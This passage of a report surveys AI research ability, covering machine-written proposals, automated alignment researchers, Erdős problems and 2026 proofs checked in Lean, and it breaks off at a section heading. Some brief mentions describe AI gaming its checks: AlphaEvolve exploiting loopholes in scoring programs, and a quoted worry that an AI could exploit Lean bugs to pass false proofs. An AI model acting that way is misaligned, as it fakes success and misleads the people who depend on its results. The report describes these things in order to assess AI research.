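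Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to each propose a new way of prompting language models. Each had ten days and received $300. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote a competing proposal on each researcher's topic. The agent generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates to leave about 200, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs. Si also picked a second set of 49 from the model's ideas by hand.

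A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that the prose would not reveal the source. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10:

| Average score | People's ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
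| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty held up whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were small enough to be due to chance.

The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared the best of thousands of machine-written ideas with fairly ordinary ones from researchers who were mostly PhD students. The reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and barely with those for feasibility (0.10), so an exciting but impractical proposal could still do well.

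### Carrying the ideas out

The same team then tested how the ideas turned out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, gave 43 researchers one proposal each, chosen at random within their preferred topics. People had written 19 of the proposals and the model 24. The researchers did not know which they had. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, and they could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind. These are the average scores before and after:

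| Average score | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, and their lead disappeared. The evidence that they ended up worse is weaker. When each idea is given one average score, the final differences could be due to chance. If each of the 181 reviews is counted as independent, all the differences except the one for novelty are significant, but that assumption is doubtful because four or five reviewers judged each project.

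The ranking changed mainly because the first reviewers had to imagine the results. Some wrote that they were assuming the method would work. The second group could see how well it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. The model also often proposed impressive studies that were too expensive to run. One of its plans called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's output, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the plan used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized that choice. Researchers replaced human studies in this way for six of the model's ideas, but leaving those ideas out did not change the conclusions.

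Luck probably also explains some of the fall. The 24 machine-written ideas had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness before anyone tried them, compared with about 5.5 for all such ideas in the first study. Ideas that happen to get generous first reviews tend to score lower when reviewed again, and this could account for up to half a point of the 1.9-point drop.

In 2024 a language model could write proposals that experts found new and exciting, but its ideas worked no better than those of PhD students, and perhaps worse. All the ideas concerned prompting, which limits how far the result applies to other research. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, and unlike current agents it could not test anything before writing its proposals.

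### Methods borrowed without credit

A novelty score depends on what the reviewer has read, so Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research was plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from the program Si and colleagues had used, four proposals Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten full papers by The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI.

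The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5. A 5 meant the method matched, part for part, the methods in one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant a significant portion of the document mixed two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check.

Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%), seven of them with a score of 5. The total rises to 18 (36%) if it includes cases in which the authors could not be reached. Only two documents scored 1. All the documents that scored 5 had passed an automated check, in which a language model searches a database of papers and compares the closest ones with the new text. Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases.

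"Plagiarism" here means overlap with earlier work, however it arose. The model may have reproduced a method from its training data, or it may have worked out an obvious next step that somebody had already published. Either way, the idea isn't original. But the experts checked only machine-written documents for overlap, so the study can't show how much an equally thorough search would have found in people's proposals. The reviewers in the 2024 study, who saw proposals from both people and models, linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to argue that an idea was not new.

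### Whole papers

The AI Scientist generates an idea for an experiment, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by a second version of the system for peer review at an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' permission. One paper, which reported that a training technique had not helped, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. This was enough for acceptance, but the company withdrew the paper as agreed beforehand.

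Workshops at such conferences are side events with lower standards. They typically accept well over half of submissions, while the main conference accepts roughly a quarter to a third. Sakana AI's staff had picked the three papers from a larger number, and the company itself judged that none was good enough for the main conference. Luck also matters, because even if each paper had only a one-in-three chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in about 70% of the time.

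Another company, Intology, announced later that year that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which is much harder to get into. People had checked the work and prepared the figures. Both cases show that a system can produce a paper that reviewers accept, but they are weaker evidence that the research was sound or useful, because reviewers seldom rerun the experiments.

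### Research with a score to improve

It is easier to tell how well a model carries out research when success is a number. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

recovered gap = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

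If a weak model gets 60% and a strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%, a strong model that gets 75% when trained by the weak one has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5. Anthropic reported that nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of model misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data for small open models, trained the models, measured the results on public benchmarks and tried again. They found methods that reduced all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had not simply fitted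 their methods to the tests.

The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. The comparison was uneven because it set the best ideas from the agents' runs, refined through repeated testing, against the researchers' average idea. Still, being able to test ideas repeatedly and with little effort is a real advantage when a benchmark can distinguish good ideas from bad ones, and the 2024 agent had no comparable way to test its ideas.

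Part of the agents' success could come from fast programming instead of good experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by having the model choose the experiments and interpret the results while a fixed second agent wrote all the code. It compared the model with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. To match the best expert's score on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing time by a factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide, but the result supports the view that the best models now design experiments at least as well as specialists when somebody else has chosen the problem.

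### Which research is worth doing

Choosing a research question seems to be harder for large language models than designing a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models came close to the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind them on concrete approaches. However, the test scores models on how well they predict what researchers will do, so a good idea that nobody else had would count against a model.

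*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. At first, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and estimated that another expert would agree on 77% of them.

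The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the expert's favourite in 60% of the pairs. Most of the others scored near 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on other tasks. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking is not reliable.

The low scores reflect a correctable bias as well as poor judgement. Baig and colleagues found that when two proposals answered the same question, the models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. When the two proposals answered different questions, Claude Fable 5 got 69% right, much closer to the experts' accuracy.

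That habit may not last, but some weaknesses of models as judges have persisted. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used newer models to repeat the tests behind 50 published findings. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, but model judges favoured their own output more strongly than before. This matters for any system that generates thousands of ideas and relies on a model to pick the best.

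The experts' preferences are not a reliable measure of a proposal's worth either. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried the proposals out. In Si and colleagues' follow-up, the scores ideas received before they were carried out were mostly only weakly correlated with their scores afterwards, and the machine-written ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the rest. A model that matched the experts perfectly on TASTE could replace their first opinion of a proposal, but it would share their mistakes. To find out whether people or models are better at recognising good research in advance, someone would have to carry out both the proposals they chose and the ones they rejected.

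## Open mathematical problems up to the unit distance result

Experts can check a proposed proof for an open mathematical problem, whereas they have to guess whether the idea in a research proposal will work. Past failures to solve the problem also give some idea of how hard it was. A correct solution is strong evidence against memorisation, because nobody had written the answer down before.

Such a solution can still be less impressive than it seems, because the answer may already exist in a forgotten paper or a person may have supplied the decisive idea in the prompt. Companies also announce their successes more readily than their failures. Failed attempts don't make a later proof less valid, but without knowing how many there were, nobody can tell how reliable the model is.

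### Searching for programs

The earliest new results came from systems that used a language model to write small programs. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one, FunSearch, in Nature in December 2023. They tried it on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions in every dimension so that no three lie on a line. Lines in this grid wrap round at the edges. The grid has 6,561 points in eight dimensions, and the largest previously known set had 496.

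The language model wrote short functions that gave each point a priority. An ordinary program added points in order of priority, skipped any that would complete a line, and counted the points added. The functions with the best counts went back into the prompt for the model to improve. After about a million attempts, the search found a set of 512 points. The set was new, so the model could not have memorised it. But a scoring program selected the results, as a person had done for Lenat's program in the 1970s, and the model only had to write a useful variation once in very many attempts.

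AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor, lets Google's Gemini models rewrite whole programs. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. It was very good at finding loopholes in the scoring programs. On several famous conjectures, it found only constructions that mathematicians already knew.

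This method needs a score that separates better attempts from worse ones. It suits questions about a single object, such as a set of points in eight dimensions. But many conjectures concern how a quantity grows without limit, and no finite example can refute them.

### Old answers and new ones

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website in 2023, and AI companies later began using the list as a benchmark. Some of the problems are deep, while others had received little attention. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

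In October 2025 OpenAI said that its model had solved ten open Erdős problems. *The Verification Problem* (Korbonits, 2026) recounts that the model had instead found existing solutions in the literature, and that Bloom publicly corrected the claim. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it shows that a model can search the literature, not that it can solve an open problem.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, announced at Christmas 2025 that a language model had solved Problem 333, about sums of sets of integers. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof of that one,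 and another AI tool, Aristotle, formally checked the logic.

Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price also gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. Their prompting and checking affected the model's effort and which attempts Price kept, but did not supply the mathematics. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results.

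Google DeepMind's researchers reported how many problems they tried, which makes their results more informative about reliability. In January 2026 a team ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Gemini solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. That team tried only problems that people had already translated into formal logic.

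### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem was much better known than the Erdős problems that models had solved before. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. In April 2026 Bloom put it on a list of ten outstanding Erdős problems, partly to answer people who had concluded from the earlier AI solutions that all Erdős problems were trivial. OpenAI (2026) announced the solution on 20 May.

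A row of n points, each one unit from the next, has n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid has about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a way to get more pairs from the grid by using a larger distance and then rescaling. For example, in a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, two points are √65 apart if one is 1 across and 8 up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Changing the order and the signs gives 16 such steps. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1.

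The steps come from factorising 65 with the help of i, the square root of −1. Among numbers of the form a + bi, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair gives different steps of the same length:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Every further prime that splits like this doubles the number of steps, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. Each one also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger. With the best choice of primes, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 because log log n grows without limit, though very slowly.

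Erdős conjectured that if the largest possible number of unit-distance pairs among n points in the plane is written as a power of n, the exponent tends to 1 as n grows. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the exponent can't exceed 4/3 in the long run, and nobody has improved that limit since. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for arbitrarily large n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero.

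### Letting the degree grow

The proof replaces the numbers a + bi with a larger number field, a system of numbers made by adding roots such as i and √3 to the ordinary fractions. The degree D of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. It is 2 for a + bi and 4 for a + bi + c√3 + di√3. In a field of degree D, an ordinary prime can split into up to D factors. These form D/2 pairs, with two choices for each pair, so t primes can give up to 2^(Dt/2) steps of the same length.

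A higher degree also means more points, because each point now has D coordinates. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (What's new, 2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog, a rough calculation compares the two effects. If the primes are all of about size T, then

n ≈ T^(Dt/2)

steps from each point ≈ 2^(Dt/2) ≈ n^(log 2 / log T)

The last exponent does not depend on the degree. In any one field, a larger arrangement needs more primes, and therefore larger ones, so T grows, the exponent shrinks to zero, and the result is Erdős's bound again. But if the degree grows while the primes stay the same, T does not change. Primes of around 100 would give an exponent of 0.15, before some substantial reductions.

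Each number in the field still marks a single point in the plane. The points crowd together, which is allowed because the problem only counts pairs at distance 1. Changing the signs of the roots in a number gives its other versions, as 1 + √2 becomes 1 − √2. The proof selects a finite set of points by keeping only numbers whose versions are all fairly small. It also uses fields in which a step of length 1 has length 1 in every version, so most of these steps from a chosen point lead to another chosen point.

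The main difficulty comes from factorisation. In complicated fields, primes often split into ideals, which behave like factors but need not correspond to actual numbers. The ideals fall into a limited number of classes, and dividing one ideal by another in the same class gives an actual number. If a million combinations of factors fall into a thousand classes, some class must contain at least a thousand combinations, and those yield actual steps. The proof therefore needs fields of ever higher degree in which the number of classes grows more slowly than the number of combinations and the chosen primes still split completely. Number theorists already knew how to build such fields.

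The original proof did not give a value for δ. A simplified version by nine mathematicians gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised this to 0.014. By July the best known value was about 0.036. Judging by the leading terms of the formulas, even a construction with that value produces more unit distances than Erdős's grid only when the number of points, n, has something like a hundred million digits, so nobody could have found the counterexample by trying arrangements on a computer.

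### What was already known

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Their companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), traces many of its parts to earlier work:

| Part of the argument | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| Treating the grid as numbers a + bi | Implicit in Erdős's construction of 1946 |
| Sorting ideals into classes to find actual numbers | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, after an idea of Michel and Soundararajan |
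| Endless sequences of suitable fields | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Primes that split completely in all of those fields | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Using such fields for codes and for packing spheres | Lenstra; Litsyn and Tsfasman |

Alon and colleagues call letting the field's degree grow without limit a novel ingredient. They also say the key novelty is in two lemmas, one that produces many steps of length 1 and one that turns those steps into a set of points. According to Arul Shankar, one of the group of nine, Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes, and the new argument does the reverse.

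Will Sawin explains that specialists had little reason to try this, because someone generalising Erdős's grid would naturally start with one larger field, find the same bound, and conclude that the choice of field made no difference. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He thought of increasing the degree but considered it "very scary" because the calculations are hard to keep track of and often lead nowhere.

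The model's proof was valid but could be simpler. It used many primes, but Sawin noticed after reading it that high powers of a single prime are enough. Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the write-up did not properly cite closely related work.

### Recombination or originality

A smaller result shows how merely recombining known ideas can solve a problem. Benjamin Grayzel, a student at Dartmouth College, used Gemini to solve Problem 659, which asks for a set of points with few different distances overall but at least three among any four points. Grayzel writes in *Erdos 659* that others had already proposed stretching a grid by an irrational number and had dealt with most of the forbidden shapes. Gemini recalled a theorem that almost supplied the missing part and rearranged the problem to fit it. Grayzel says in Barath's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) that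 there is now "a fuzzy boundary" between what an AI newly contributes and what comes from the literature.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and later suggest a sequence of number fields of increasing degree. He says he is "speculating wildly", but he thinks the series would be fairly short and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's near-solution of Erdős's related distinct distances problem would have needed a longer one.

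Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He nevertheless wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal.

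The other appraisals also combine praise with reservations. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Bloom asked whether it taught anyone something new about the problem and answered with a "moderated yes". He thought it showed that number theory matters more to such questions than people had suspected, but that it brought no powerful new geometric tool, as a proof of the conjecture probably would have. He also thought that to find theEXAMPLE, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, doubt Erdős's conjecture, believe that his construction was worth generalising and know the right number theory, and that hardly anyone met all these conditions. Wood believes that a group of suitable experts could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

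These explanations make the result less mysterious without making it less original. Hints are easier to write once the answer is known, and the one about increasing the degree contains the main new idea. Tsimerman, who would have accepted the paper for any journal, warned that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious". He could compare the proof with his own failed attempt. Although he left academia for OpenAI two months later, his assessment agrees with those of his co-authors.

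According to Shankar, most of the model's chain of thought went into looking for a counterexample. A model that simply followed the prevailing opinion in its training text would have tried to prove the conjecture. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, an edited summary, includes many approaches that failed. In one, the model added up unit steps in unrelated directions, which gives only about n log n unit-distance pairs. It also tried roots of unity and finite fields before looking more closely at number fields.

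Human mathematicians often combine known tools too. Litt compares the disproof with Zeev Dvir's solution of the Kakeya problem for finite fields and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, both short and clever answers to well-known questions. Dvir relied on basic facts about polynomials and Huang on a standard theorem about matrices, but mathematicians still consider both proofs original. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* accepts that the model worked with known ideas but adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. William Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), calls the line between combining known ideas and inventing new ones "very thin".

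Mathematicians quickly applied the new idea to other problems. Four of them, including Bloom and Sawin, used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, another old problem of Erdős's. *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) extends the result from pairs of points to copies of any fixed pattern, such as a triangle. These papers also combine existing tools, including one from a language model, so a definition of originality that excluded the unit distance disproof on those grounds would exclude them too.

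The distinction between finding a new combination and building a new theory is more defensible. People had also chosen the problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that a mathematician solves a problem as part of a broader programme, while the models "don't have broader agendas". In an August post reproduced in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), Gowers observed that the models' most notable results tended to be examples and counterexamples. He thought the models were also pretty good at proving general statements, but that their strongest theorems were mostly not at the level of those examples and counterexamples.

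### What OpenAI disclosed, and later rediscoveries

OpenAI says that an AI wrote the problem statement given to the model, and that an AI grading system judged the solution before the company's mathematicians examined it closely. According to a comment on Gasarch's post, the published prompt asked the model to settle the conjecture either way. If so, the prompt gave no hint to look for a counterexample. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" but urged scepticism, and Gasarch reports that Marcus considers it AI-assisted. Gasarch trusted the nine mathematicians and called it AI-generated, though he allowed that there may be a continuum between the two. People chose the problem, checked the proof and edited the paper, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that they supplied the idea.

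OpenAI disclosed much less about its failures. In its announcement, it said that it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but it did not name the model or say how many problems there were or how many false proofs the model produced. OpenAI published success rates on the unit distance problem for different amounts of computing, but these don't show how the model did on the rest of the collection. Wood warned that people who see only this success can easily draw the wrong conclusions, because models have often produced supposed proofs that turned out to be wrong.

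Other companies' models soon reached similar results. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Anthropic gave the problem to isolated copies of Claude Mythos, which often took a different route. Litt called the result of that route "a bit worse". Tao's blog explains that this construction increases both the number of primes and the degree, and needs less number theory. It gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs, more than Erdős's grid but fewer than OpenAI's construction. Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well.

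Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (*Stellar Colosseum*, 2026) later gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Their software has many copies of a model propose strategies, criticize each other's proposals and pass on lessons, including those from failed attempts. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which would have been a valuable hint if the prompt included it. A draft is also weaker evidence than a proof that experts have checked. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro was publicly available before OpenAI announced its result, so the decisive idea may not have required an unreleased model.

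## The proofs of autumn 2026 and the dispute over credit and understanding

The mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof could read it and simplify it. Between September and December 2026, AI systems settled several other famous problems, and some of the proofs were so long that nobody had read them when they came out. These proofs were written in Lean, so programs could check them. Mathematicians therefore argued less about whether the results were correct than about who deserved the credit and what a proof is worth if no person understands it.

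### Five famous problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The term (u · ∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along, νΔu is the smoothing effect of viscosity, and f is an outside force. The first term grows with the square of the velocity, so fast motion can make itself faster. In the simpler equation dx/dt = x², if x starts at 1, then x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Whether viscosity always prevents this in a fluid is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented an internal system's proof that viscosity does not always prevent it. The proof uses a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows, and leaves open whether this can happen without one.

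On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP, because a running time such as 2^(n/log n) eventually falls below any such limit as n grows but is still much longer than polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

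OpenAI released a second proof the same day, showing that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long calculated with it by replacing space and time with a grid of points, but nobody had proved that a consistent theory remains when the grid spacing shrinks to zero. A committee of five outside experts accepted the computer-checked proof in November. Proving existence is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lowest energy above empty space is greater than zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

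The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has a 1/ln x chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected on this basis by little more than √n. For n = 1 trillion, the difference is about 38,000, while √n is a million. In the usual formulation, all the interesting zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. By October AI had proved that the real part is always within 3/8 of 1/2. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions.

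In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture said that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The papers construct "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

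Four of these five results construct something (a flow, an algorithm, a theory or a sphere), which fits Gowers's remark that the models' most notable work tends to consist of examples and counterexamples. The exception is the Riemann hypothesis, which no single example could prove because it is a statement about infinitely many zeros.

### What a check in Lean guarantees

Alpöge released no paper, only about 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified this one after a day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

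The volunteers also checked that Alpöge's theorem was the real hypothesis, because a long program could in principle redefine "zero" or "zeta function" and prove something easier. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so the volunteers put it in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code. They then used two independent tools to confirm that his theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

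The remaining possibility is a mistake in Lean itself. Aaronson, a computer scientist, notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. He saw no sign of this here. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so all of them would have had to err for a false proof to pass. Two of these programs come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that another, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends.

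These checks make it about as certain as anything in mathematics that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms. They don't show why the hypothesis is true, which ideas in the proof are new, or who came up with them.

### How much people steered the work

The clearest case of a model working alone is Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI published its own refutation ten days later, so the model could not have copied it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 377 other results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports, citing Quanta Magazine, that most of them came from a single prompt.

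People did more to start the Navier–Stokes work. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set an internal model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI says the agents had a proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to put it into Lean and verify it. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who spoke to the company before the announcement, says he learned that a team had first given the model easier problems. If so, people helped to plan the approach as well as choosing the problem.

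Alpöge was much more involved in the Riemann proof. His model for it was a method that Sergei Stepanov had devised for a related problem, which asks how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. One builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero to a high order, as x³ is zero to order 3 at x = 0. If a polynomial of degree D is zero to order m at each of N points, then

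N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

A high order m therefore gives a tight limit on the number of solutions. The method is hard to apply to whole numbers because finding zeros of high order involves something like taking derivatives, and it is unclear what the derivative of a whole number would be.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the next step. Ideas from a simplified version of the problem led him and Claude to replace the high order with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would replace one order. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts for X = 1 million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such moments. He wrote that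 he had guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him "near the finish line". They had worked together for months, though the steps in his timeline run only from 6 October to 16 November.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses the human contribution, saying that as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge guided Claude extensively, but that doesn't show Claude needed the guidance. The 3-SAT algorithm is evidence that a Claude model can find the central idea for a major problem without a guide. By Alpöge's account, Claude also did much more than fill in details. A human colleague who had contributed as much would have been a co-author. However, Alpöge works at Anthropic, and outsiders can't yet check his account against a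 full record of the conversations.

Marcus also argues that the result depended on Lean, on Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics and on a field in which programs can check every step. He compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not generalise to much else. His point about checking is a good one, since a model that reasons over thousands of pages needs a way to catch its errors, and few other fields offer one as reliable. But Lean mostly checks arguments that a person or model has already found, so it can't have been the main source of the ideas. The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model.

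### Missing credit

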